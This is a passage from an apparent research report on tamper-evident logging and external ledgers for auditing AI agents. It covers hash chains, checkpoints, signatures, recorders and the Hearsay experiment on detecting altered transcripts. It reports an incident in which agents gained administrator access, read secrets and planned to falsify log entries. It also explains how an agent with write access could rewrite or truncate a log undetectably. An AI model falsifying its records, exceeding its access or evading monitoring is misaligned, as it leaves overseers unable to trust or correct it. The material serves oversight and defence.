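Weng's prototype ties an approval to an action with a fingerprint called a *cryptographic hash*, and logs can use hashes too. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a one-line log entry or an entire database into 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to recover the data from its hash or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

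Storing a hash beside each log entry would catch a careless edit but not a deletion, because the hash would disappear along with its entry. In a *hash chain*, each hash is computed from its own entry and the previous hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the formula as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is entry number i, Cᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins data end to end.

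Suppose the refund agent's log has four entries. The customer asks for a refund, the agent pays $400, the agent emails a receipt, and the agent closes the case. Someone with access to the file wants to change the payment in the second entry to $40. A checking program recalculates each hash from the entry's text and the stored hash before it, and stops at the first mismatch.

| What the editor has changed | First check that fails |
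|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | Entry 2, whose text no longer produces its stored hash |
| The text and hash of entry 2 | Entry 3, whose stored hash depends on the old hash of entry 2 |
| Also the hash of entry 3 | Entry 4, whose stored hash depends on the old hash of entry 3 |
| Also the hash of entry 4 | None |

After the last change, the log is a valid chain in which the agent paid $40. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can make these changes quickly. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a filter for agents' tool calls built into an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds per chained entry. At that speed, rewriting a million entries would take less than a second.

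Removing entries from the end is easier still, because the remaining entries already form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for tracking agents that work across several organisations, has this weakness. In a short test, its log detected a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or inputs, but it did not detect the deletion of entries from the end because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

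### Checkpoints

Someone else can guard against this by keeping a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries it covers. If an overseer recorded the hash of entry 4 before the edit, the rewritten log will end in a different hash, however carefully the editor repaired the chain. The last hash depends on every entry before it, so the overseer needs only those 32 bytes and the count.

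*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that decides which tool calls an agent may make and runs on a different machine from the agent. The service supplies the latest hash from its log on request, so the operator can copy it to outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. The paper concedes that someone with enough access could rewrite the entire log, and that only an outside copy of the hash would reveal the rewrite.

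A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when somebody took it. If the overseer takes one every day at noon and an agent seizes the log at 11 a.m., the agent can rewrite the last 23 hours of entries. A checkpoint also can't restore anything. An overseer who holds only the final hash of the refund log can tell that some entry has changed, but not which one or what it originally contained. Finding that out requires a copy of the original entries.

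### Signatures

A signer produces a *digital signature* with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the harness signs each hash in the chain, an editor who lacks the private key can't complete the last step in the table, because the new hash of entry 4 needs a new signature.

Signatures protect a log only as well as the private key is protected. If a signing key had been within reach of OpenAI's agents in July, it could have been among the secrets they read.

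Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They put signed logs at the top because outsiders can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it leaves out who holds the signing key. A company that signs its own log reaches the top level and can still replace the log with a different one that has equally valid signatures. Signing each entry also doesn't stop someone from deleting the last few, as the test of ATI's signed log showed.

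Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added to an existing log can't show that the log was unaltered beforehand. An investigator who signs transcripts on arrival therefore protects them only from that day on.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, but they did not name the algorithms. Signatures meant to last for years therefore need review.

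### Keys that change after every entry

A machine that signs its own log needs access to the signing key, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. If the key never changes, the intruder can forge any entry in the log, including those written before the break-in. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this problem in a 1997 technical report on *forward integrity*, the property that an intruder cannot alter earlier entries without detection. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to achieve it with little computation.

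One method starts with a secret key that the logging machine shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the logging machine computes an authentication code with the current key, and nobody without that key can produce the code. The code covers the latest hash in the chain, and therefore all the entries up to that point. The logging machine then hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one.

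An intruder who breaks in after entry 4 finds the key for entry 5 but can't recover the earlier keys from it, because hashing can't be reversed. The intruder can delete the $400 payment but can't replace it with a $40 payment that passes the check. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recreate every later key and test every code. When a log ends normally, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key, which stops an intruder from passing off a shortened log as a finished one.

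Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who arrives before the machine has replaced the key can still alter the current entry. An agent breaks in by making a tool call, so the harness should write the entry and replace the key before it runs the call. Agent Mesh writes its tool-execution entry after the tool returns, so an agent could hide the call that gave it control.

The conference version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the method's limits. An intruder who takes over the machine controls what it logs from then on. Cryptography can reveal deletions but can't prevent them; that requires storage nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. If the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, it should simply send each entry there immediately.

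Most agents have a network connection, so sending their log entries to another machine immediately is the better choice. Changing keys are worth the trouble on machines deliberately cut off from the network, including isolated test environments like the one OpenAI meant to build for ExploitGym. Ordinary computers can also use changing keys. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* describes how the Ghaf software platform seals each virtual machine's system logs separately and lets people verify exported copies on another computer.

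If a log is protected by a shared secret, anyone who can check it can also forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) solves this by separating the creation of a log from its verification, so an outside auditor can check an agent's log without being able to write one.

### Proofs from a tree of hashes

Checking one entry in a chain is slow because an auditor needs everything between that entry and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach calculated that a chain might require 800 megabytes of data to prove that a log of 80 million entries contains a particular one. Their prototype needs about 3 kilobytes.

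It arranges the hashes in a tree. For the refund log, the program hashes each of the four entries, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It hashes those two values to get a single *root*, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that the $400 payment, entry 2, belongs under that root, the operator gives the auditor the payment entry, the hash of entry 1 and the joint hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes the payment entry, combines the result with the other two hashes in the same way, and checks whether the final value matches the root.

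Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to the documentation of Quipu-Log, a logging program that uses such trees. Crosby and Wallach's upper limit is twice that, 40 hashes, because their proofs also have to lead to the newest entry in a log that is still growing.

A similar proof between two roots lets an overseer who kept January's root confirm that February's log still contains all of January's entries, in the same order, without downloading any of them.

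Crosby and Wallach also label each branch of the tree with information such as its largest payment. If an overseer asks for every refund above $300, the operator can supply the matching entries and prove that none is missing, because the label on each skipped branch shows that it contains no payment above $300. This would be useful for reviewing agents, whose logs are too long to read. However, the operator has to choose the kinds of labels when creating the log, and a search can't find a refund that the harness never logged.

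A tamper-evident log still needs an auditor. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be completely dishonest, and they point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it. A dishonest operator could also keep two valid logs and show one to a customer and the other to an auditor. The customer and the auditor would discover this only by comparing roots.

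*Transparency logs* make such comparisons routine. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, they began as a way to monitor the certificates that identify websites, and people now use them for software and AI models. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes a further safeguard in which outside witnesses countersign each checkpoint after confirming that it is consistent with the earlier ones they saw. An operator who wants to show two conflicting histories then needs enough of the witnesses to cooperate.

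### Recorders built for agents

Nian and colleagues argue that agent logs can be tamper-evident in practice, based on a program they built called Aegis. It intercepts each of the model's tool calls before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. For each call, Aegis records the tool's name, the full inputs, the output, the time and the decision in a signed hash chain. It doesn't record the full chain of delegation, so if one agent passes a job to another, the log may not show who started it.

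Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. That includes the safety check and approval rules, so logging alone must add less. As a filter, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But the paper reports no attempt to alter the log, so the only evidence that it would reveal tampering is its design.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, do test tampering, and they propose a fuller record. Each entry has eight parts:

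- the action the model proposed
- the verdict of any automatic policy check
- any human approval, with the approver's identity and the prompt that person saw
- the command that actually ran
- what it changed or returned
- the documents and tool outputs the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

Recording the prompt, the command and the effect in one log entry would help a reviewer with a case like GhostApproval, where the prompt named one file and the edit changed another. Structured entries are also easier to search. In a simulated incident, a plain text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just the relevant one.

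The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design because its form varies between vendors, it raises privacy concerns and contracts may forbid storing it. These are real obstacles, but the omission removes valuable evidence. In the July incident, investigators often identified false entries by reading reasoning in which the agent planned to falsify them.

The recorder sits at the gateway through which the agent's tool calls pass. It chains the entries, builds a tree over each batch of 100 and publishes the tree's root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In a test with 10,000 simulated events, the median entry took 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one in a hundred entries took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing and signing a batch. In a replay of 38 events from real coding runs, the difference between the recorder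 and a plain log was smaller, at about 14 microseconds.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the protection by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two. They edited, deleted and reordered entries, and tried *forks*, in which a second recorder writes a different history from some point onwards.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Roots also published |
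|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% caught | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only in the last entry, where no later entry could expose the change. The tree covers that entry once its batch is closed. The bottom row matches the result for the fully rewritten refund log, since a fork is also a valid chain and only an outside checkpoint can expose it. These percentages mostly confirm that the program behaves as expected from the mathematics, and don't estimate how often it would defeat a real intruder, who would look for a way around the recorder.

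One way an agent's actions can escape the gateway's log is by not passing through the gateway. A script that the agent starts with one tool call can change hundreds of files, while the gateway records only a single request. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) places its recorder in the core of the operating system, where it captures the requests that running programs make to open files or use the network. A central machine, separate from the ones the agents use, keeps the tamper-evident log. This log is close to an independent record, but it is harder to interpret because it shows that a file was opened and not the refund that the file was for. An overseer would want the gateway's log to understand what the agent did and the operating system's log to check it against.

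These measures add too little delay to justify leaving any of them out. The checks in ATI take about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, and even Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds is less than 1% of the time for a model reply that takes a second or more.

### What a verified log leaves open

If the refund log passes every check against last month's checkpoint, the overseer knows that the entries up to the checkpoint are the same ones the log held then, in the same order, with none removed. Each of those entries must also be at least as old as the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach suggest printing roots in a newspaper for this purpose, which would establish the latest possible date of an entry without relying on the logging machine's clock.

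None of this shows that the agent paid $400. If the harness logged the wrong amount, the chain preserves the wrong amount. In a test by Dai and colleagues, a chain of false records passed verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues, like Schneier and Kelsey before them, do not guarantee that entries written after an intruder takes control of the machine are true.

A verified log can also be missing actions that never reached it. A formal proof now exists that integrity does not guarantee completeness, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day certify that the gateway was running unmodified, published code. Outsiders would then no longer have to take the operator's word that the gateway was recording, but the certification would not reveal actions that bypassed it.

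Even an accurate and complete log may not show whether an action was legitimate. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, observes that an audit trail records whatever an agent does but can't verify its intent. For example, a log might show that an agent paid a refund after reading a customer's message, but not whether it was applying company policy or obeying an instruction hidden in the message.

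When the log is missing, Nian and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They embed faint statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test with all the agents' labels removed, it identified the right agent less than a quarter of the time. The method can't recover the inputs of a tool call or repair a log that someone has altered.

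### Who holds the keys and checkpoints

Who should hold the signing key and the checkpoints depends on whom the overseer has reason to doubt. If the overseer doubts only the agent, the company can keep both on a server that neither the agent nor its harness can reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues agree that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits.

If outsiders may have to judge the company, some of the evidence has to be kept outside it. If OpenAI had sent an outside body a daily checkpoint containing a hash of its security alerts during the July incident, that body could now check whether anyone had since rewritten them. OpenAI would not have needed to reveal any alerts in advance, because the outside body could learn practically nothing about them from the hash.

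Companies that can agree on an auditor in advance can use a transparency log or a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve the blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on an auditor. They estimate that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at assumed prices. At one event per second, this leaves up to the last 100 seconds of events unprotected. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

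A public ledger still leaves the operator with some control. The operator can delay a checkpoint while altering recent entries, so somebody has to notice when one is late. The ledger also holds only hashes, so if the operator loses the entries or refuses to hand them over, the published root hash proves only that a log existed, not what it contained.

Companies can legitimately withhold entries to protect privacy, and both recorders make some allowance for this. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain after a customer's details are gone. The auditor could then prove that the service allowed the refund agent's payment request, but might no longer be able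 to recover the amount. The company therefore has to keep the contents for at least as long as anyone can dispute the payment.

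## The Hearsay experiment on whether readers can check an agent's record

Tamper-evident logs preserve whatever the harness wrote, true or false, so an auditor still needs a way to tell whether the record is accurate. The auditor usually did not observe the run and has only the record. *Hearsay*, a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues, tests whether such an auditor can check the record and what they would need to do so. The title refers to courts' reluctance to accept people's own accounts as proof of what they did.

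### What harnesses record today

The researchers first examined the public source code of sixteen agent frameworks already in use, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep a log that the program only adds to, and the other thirteen have no such log. One of the three logs has a checksum, but the program computes it itself. Fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either keep no lasting record of a session or keep one that the program rewrites or deletes in normal operation.

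A language model read the code, had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and found no checkable record anywhere. A model from a second company also found none. Two people re-judged 33 of the first model's verdicts on other features and agreed with 26, just short of the 80% target the researchers had set in advance. They did not re-judge the finding that there was no checkable record, so it rests on the models' reading. But the code is public, and a single counterexample would refute the finding. The audit left out Claude Code because its source isn't public.

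Some records lose information without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, for example, doesn't save the model replies it rejects. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) are missing from the saved transcripts, leaving gaps in 19 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, in 14 it had added a time limit that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers could not explain the other two. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model, so the model had information that a later reader of the transcript lacks.

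How often records are misleading depends on the model. An automated count, which misses some of the gaps, found 4 misleading SWE-agent records out of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A company that has tested its record-keeping with one model should test it again before switching to another.

A hash chain doesn't reveal what an agent omits or falsifies as it writes its record. Dai and colleagues added one to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made aider falsify the record as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records.

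### How the researchers tested readers

A harness may not be able to guarantee that its own record is accurate, so the Hearsay experiment tested whether a careful reader can spot what is wrong with it. The experiment used records from fourteen programming tasks. Eight use small artificial projects to recreate faults from real incidents, such as a trial-run option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six use real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of repairs to open-source software.

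Five harnesses ran the tasks. Three are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness ran each task twice, for at most seven minutes. The researchers repeated the exercise with models from two other companies.

| Set of runs | Model doing the tasks | Harnesses | Runs | Records with an altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
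| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 | 115 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 | 115 |
| Third | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 | 66 |

The readers were three language models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 33 volunteers, all acquaintances of the researchers. Each volunteer did one part of the work. Besides the harness's record, each reader received the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to say what steps the agent took, what fault it was dealing with, whether it had fixed that fault, and whether anyone had altered the record. They also had to quote the passages they relied on, and a program then identified who had written each passage.

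A script made an altered copy of each suitable record by removing one genuine entry (an omission), changing one (a rewrite) or adding one for something that never happened (a fabrication). The original and the altered copy went to separate sessions, so no reader could compare them.

To make the alterations careful, the researchers showed Claude both copies side by side and kept improving the script until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. Claude chose correctly 84% of the time at first and 57.5% after five rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek, given the same final pairs, was right 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. Tuning the alterations against Claude probably did little to make it look worse as a reader, because it later detected 46% of the alterations it had recognised side by side and 52% of those it had not.

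### Correct answers and overrated evidence

With the records, Claude named the fault in 91% of the primary runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. None of them did so in more than 17% when given only the finished code. Five volunteers read one record for each of the 14 tasks, and a majority of them named the fault in 11 tasks.

The exact percentages depend on how strict the marking is. They come from the majority verdict of three grader models. The strictest grader alone would have given Claude 72%, DeepSeek 59% and Gemini 49%. Human graders who re-marked a sample were also stricter than the majority. The three readers ranked in the same order under every grader.

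These answers could also come from sources other than the harness's record. The researchers gave Claude the same two items with a recording of the run made from outside the harness, which included what the harness had printed on the screen. Claude still named the fault in 86% of runs, compared with 64% when it had only the two items.

The models were much worse at judging how well their answers were supported. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but the program found that only 69% did. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%. Even the program's figures overstate the support, because they count tool output that the harness itself had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, all of it in the two items the researchers had supplied. Depending on the model, 4% to 15% of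 the quotations did not appear anywhere in the material.

An overseer who uses a model to review transcripts should therefore have a program look up each quotation and identify its source, because the model will overstate the strength of its evidence if asked. The same overconfidence appeared in the runs with GPT-5.5, where Claude overstated its evidence by 30 percentage points and DeepSeek by 47.

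### Detection rates and false alarms

The readers struggled to recognise altered records. The last column below shows the results their error rates would give at an imaginary company with 1,000 records, 10 of them altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Alarms at the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 5 correct, 52 false |
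| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 5 correct, 198 false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 9 correct, 413 false |
| Majority of three volunteers | 37% | 10% | 4 correct, 95 false |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reader who called every record altered would score 100% and tell the auditor nothing. Gemini had the highest detection rate, 85%, but it was only about twice as likely to raise an alarm over an altered record as over a clean one. Claude missed half of the alterations, but it was about nine times as likely to raise an alarm over an altered record as over a clean one, so its alarms are much stronger evidence.

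The difference matters more when altered records are rarer than in the experiment, where they made up half of the total. The imaginary company would have to investigate 422 records flagged by Gemini to find 9 altered ones, or 57 flagged by Claude to find 5. Claude might be useful for choosing which records to examine first, if the company had some other way of checking them, but neither model could certify that a record is sound.

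The researchers caused some of Gemini's false alarms by replacing repeated text in some records with placeholders. Gemini judged 18 of 20 clean SWE-agent records, which are full of placeholders, to be altered. The researchers estimate that the placeholders added about ten percentage points to Gemini's false-alarm rate, which would still be the highest in the table without them.

Omissions were harder to notice than fabrications. DeepSeek flagged 80% of the copies with a fabricated entry but only 22% of those with an omission. It also flagged 20% of clean records, so it did little better than guessing on omissions. Claude flagged 66% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. Bigger changes were no easier to spot than small ones.

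The falsely written aider records were a different test because they were wrong from the start. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each record was a faithful account of the run. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its answers didn't help tell the two kinds apart.

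Claude did much better with the invented claim that every test had passed, which it flagged in all 14 records. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, but it also flagged 11 of the honest records. When the researchers asked Claude only what happened in the run, it quoted the invented claim as the agent's own report all 14 times. A reviewer who asks a model to summarise a transcript should also ask it separately whether anything else in the transcript supports the agent's report.

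### Comparing two records in both directions

A harness can't do its job without calling the model and acting on the computer. Dai and colleagues observe both from outside the harness and keep the result in an independent record, which they call the *ledger*. The method has six steps:

1. The harness can reach the model only through a separate program, which copies every request and every reply.
2. Other software on the same computer notes every process that starts, whether it ended successfully, and every file that changes.
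3. This information goes into the ledger, a database that accepts new entries but no changes. A hash chain and a public timestamp protect the entries afterwards.
4. When the run is over, a script divides the harness's record into units. Each unit is one piece of the agent's text, the inputs of one tool call or the output of one tool.
5. The first check looks in the harness's record for every unit of model traffic in the ledger. A unit that isn't there is an omission.
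6. The second check looks in the ledger for every unit in the harness's record. A unit that isn't there is a fabrication or a rewrite.

If the refund agent requested a $400 payment and the harness recorded $40, the first check would show that the $400 request is missing from the record, and the second would show that the $40 request never happened. Only the first check could reveal that the harness left out another payment, and only the second could reveal that it added a fake confirmation from the bank.

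A harness also writes some text that never passes to or from the model, such as a note that it did not carry out an action. Each record format therefore needs a short list of exemptions so that the second check does not report this text as fabricated. The exemptions depend on where the text appears in the record, not on its content.

The idea of a two-way comparison is slightly older. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (March 2026), Vispute and Kadam proposed comparing an agent's own list of its steps with tool calls that separate software had captured. In their example, an agent reports that it searched a data centre region in Montreal, but the request it sent names Ashburn. They planned to measure how well the comparison works but reported no results.

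### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tried the two checks on progressively harder material.

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider records written falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Primary set, with the clean copy available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out records, mostly read under existing rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 before later exemptions) |
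| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The primary set was an easy test because the researchers had written the rules using those records, and the program could compare each altered copy with its original. A real auditor has one unfamiliar record and no original. The held-out test imitated those conditions using records from the second set of runs, and the checks still flagged 109 of 115 alterations.

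The false alarm results from the held-out test need more caution. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the second check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model because the run has ended, so the check can't find it in the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The researchers had already exempted this output for one record format, and they extended the exemption to two others after seeing the results. That reduced the false alarms to one, but because the change came after the results, the lower count doesn't show how well the extended exemption would work on new data.

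The 84 runs with GPT-5.5 settle most of that doubt, since the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The second check flagged none of the clean records. The first check reported missing entries in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact left those tool calls out. A check that never reported anything would also produce no false alarms, so the researchers tested for this by comparing 199 clean records with the ledgers of other runs, and the second check flagged all 199.

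The Hearsay experiment later added cline and opencode under the same rules, and the second check raised no false alarms across what were now 140 clean records. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, and all the runs used the same fourteen tasks. The opencode result also depends on a correction made afterwards. The scoring script chosen in advance couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. Once the export was decoded, the check found all 8.

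An auditor would also have to deal with real but harmless differences. The first check flagged 6 of the 28 unaltered cline records because cline saves long files in shortened form. A person would have to look at each flagged record to be sure nobody had altered it.

A model with access to the rules also tried to write fabrications that would pass the check. It found one gap, which a stricter version closed.

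Giving the ledger to the model readers instead hardly helped them name the fault. The share of primary runs in which they named it changed by about two percentage points at most, and Claude's share in the GPT-5.5 runs fell by six. The researchers didn't ask the models to look for alterations using the ledger, so a model might still be useful for explaining a mismatch that the program has found. But a program should find the mismatch, because it can compare every unit without having to judge whether a passage looks suspicious.

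### Who has to be trusted

The comparison depends on two assumptions about who controls the ledger. The first is that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by giving the harness a network with a single exit, through the program that copies the model traffic. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the runs. An agent that gained administrator access, as OpenAI's agents did in July, could undermine this protection if it could reach the system holding the ledger.

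The second assumption is that the operator, the organisation running the agent, is honest. The operator owns the database and can remove the rule that forbids changes. To check the operator, Dai and colleagues asked the company that supplies the model for its stored copies of the traffic. They obtained copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and all matched the ledger exactly.

This worked less well for cline and opencode, where the supplier returned copies of 426 of the 584 calls. All of those matched too, but the other 158 have no outside confirmation. The researchers tested only one supplier. When the operator also supplies the model, as OpenAI did in the July incident, the same company holds both copies, so their agreement gives outsiders little reassurance.

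The services that an agent uses could keep the records instead. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives. In the refund example, the payment company would write the receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public transparency log. The agent and its operator could not forge the receipt because they don't have the payment company's signing key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time in Figuera's test, which measured speed but not how well the system exposes false records.

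A receipt contains a hash of the request instead of the request itself. An owner who has a copy of the $400 request can confirm that it matches, but can't recover the amount from the receipt alone. The owner can't be sure of having every receipt, since whoever runs the public log might return ten when there are twenty. A service could also sign a false receipt to help the operator. An agent that only edits files on its own computer calls no service, so it leaves no receipts. Figuera acknowledges that no service issues these receipts yet, and that services have little reason to start.

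Receipts and a ledger would work well together, because the payment company can best confirm a refund and the ledger can record a file edit that no outside company would know about.

### What the ledger can't show

The ledger can confirm that an agent wrote "all tests pass", but not that the tests passed. A harness could also give the model a false test result and save the same result in its own record. The ledger's copy of the model traffic would then match the harness's record, and a reader who compared them would not detect the false result.

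Dai and colleagues built such a case to see whether the rest of the ledger would expose it. The ledger also shows whether each process succeeded, and a further check compared this with the results in the record. The check flagged the false result in all 11 runs that had one and flagged none of the 14 honest runs. This is good evidence for recording what the computer does as well as what the model sends and receives.

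But a note that a process failed doesn't show what the process printed, so the checks can't confirm the text of a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was in a last tool output. The checks also skip the prompts that the harness sends to the model. The ledger contains those prompts but can't show whether they match what the user typed. That would matter in a dispute over whether an agent disobeyed its instructions.

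The ledger also covers only one computer and its traffic with the model. For the refund agent, it would show the payment request and the reply that reached the model, but not whether the money left the account.

### Live products and other outside recorders

The experiment used real harnesses, several of which programmers use every day, but the runs were short and simple. The researchers answered every confirmation request in advance, so the experiment provides no evidence about records of human approval. Nobody has yet shown that the comparison works for agents that run for days, work in teams or handle email and payments.

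Keeping the rules up to date may be the hardest part of using the checks. Each record format needs its own script of 15 to 26 lines, and a product update could change the format without warning. An incomplete list of exemptions can also cause false alarms, as it did 37 times in the held-out test. An auditor should run the checks on records known to be clean after every update, and treat a sudden rise in alarms as a probable fault in the rules.

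Time and storage are much smaller obstacles. Copying the traffic added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Storing only the necessary information would take about 1.1 times as much space as the records.

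*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that software can record a commercial agent from outside, without access to its source code. It captured Claude Code's model traffic and its activity on the computer, then linked the two using timing, matching details such as file names, and records of which process had started which. AgentSight slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9%. Dai and colleagues consider it the nearest earlier system to theirs, but it doesn't compare its recording with the harness's own record. Because Claude Code can be recorded from outside, the same ledger checks might work for it if someone wrote the rules for its transcripts.

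Linking events by timing becomes unreliable when an agent's action has an effect hours later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead label each model exchange, and the operating system passes the label on to the files and processes that follow from that exchange. The overhead on Claude Code was at most 8%. They tested it in only two case studies and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or misses a connection.

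In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar recorder more systematically, though on a single prepared sequence of actions. A script started by an agent wrote a file, and a separate program later read it. Langfuse, a tool that collects what an agent application reports about itself, stopped tracking the sequence when the separate program took over. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole sequence in all 120 runs, on two kinds of computer, and slowed a demanding test by 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't record prompts or model replies, so an overseer could learn that a file came from the agent but not why the agent wrote it. It also depends on the operating system's core being sound, and it loses its labels when the computer restarts.

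All of these recorders have to run where the agent runs. A company whose agent runs on a supplier's servers can't install one there, so it has to rely on the supplier's records or on logs from any of its own systems that the agent contacts.

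## What laws and standards require, and which claims agent records can settle

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties on logging and human oversight, but they cover only AI systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*, and they don't apply yet. A company that can't install a recorder on its supplier's servers therefore can't yet rely on those duties to make the supplier keep good records.

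### Whom the AI Act's duties bind

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system professionally.

Providers must build logging into high-risk AI systems, which under the European Commission's text of *Article 12* must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that help people identify risks and major modifications, follow the system's performance after sale, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which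 events are relevant.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* cites Article 19 as also requiring providers to keep the logs they control. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers a similar duty and sets a minimum of six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer has no logs to keep if its supplier hosts the agent and doesn't hand them over.

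The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A console that hides part of a command would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because nobody can correctly interpret text they can't see. But the article sets no test for whether a display matches what the system did. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe providers' and deployers' responsibilities for reducing this bias as asymmetric. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggested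 that awareness is a weak safeguard.

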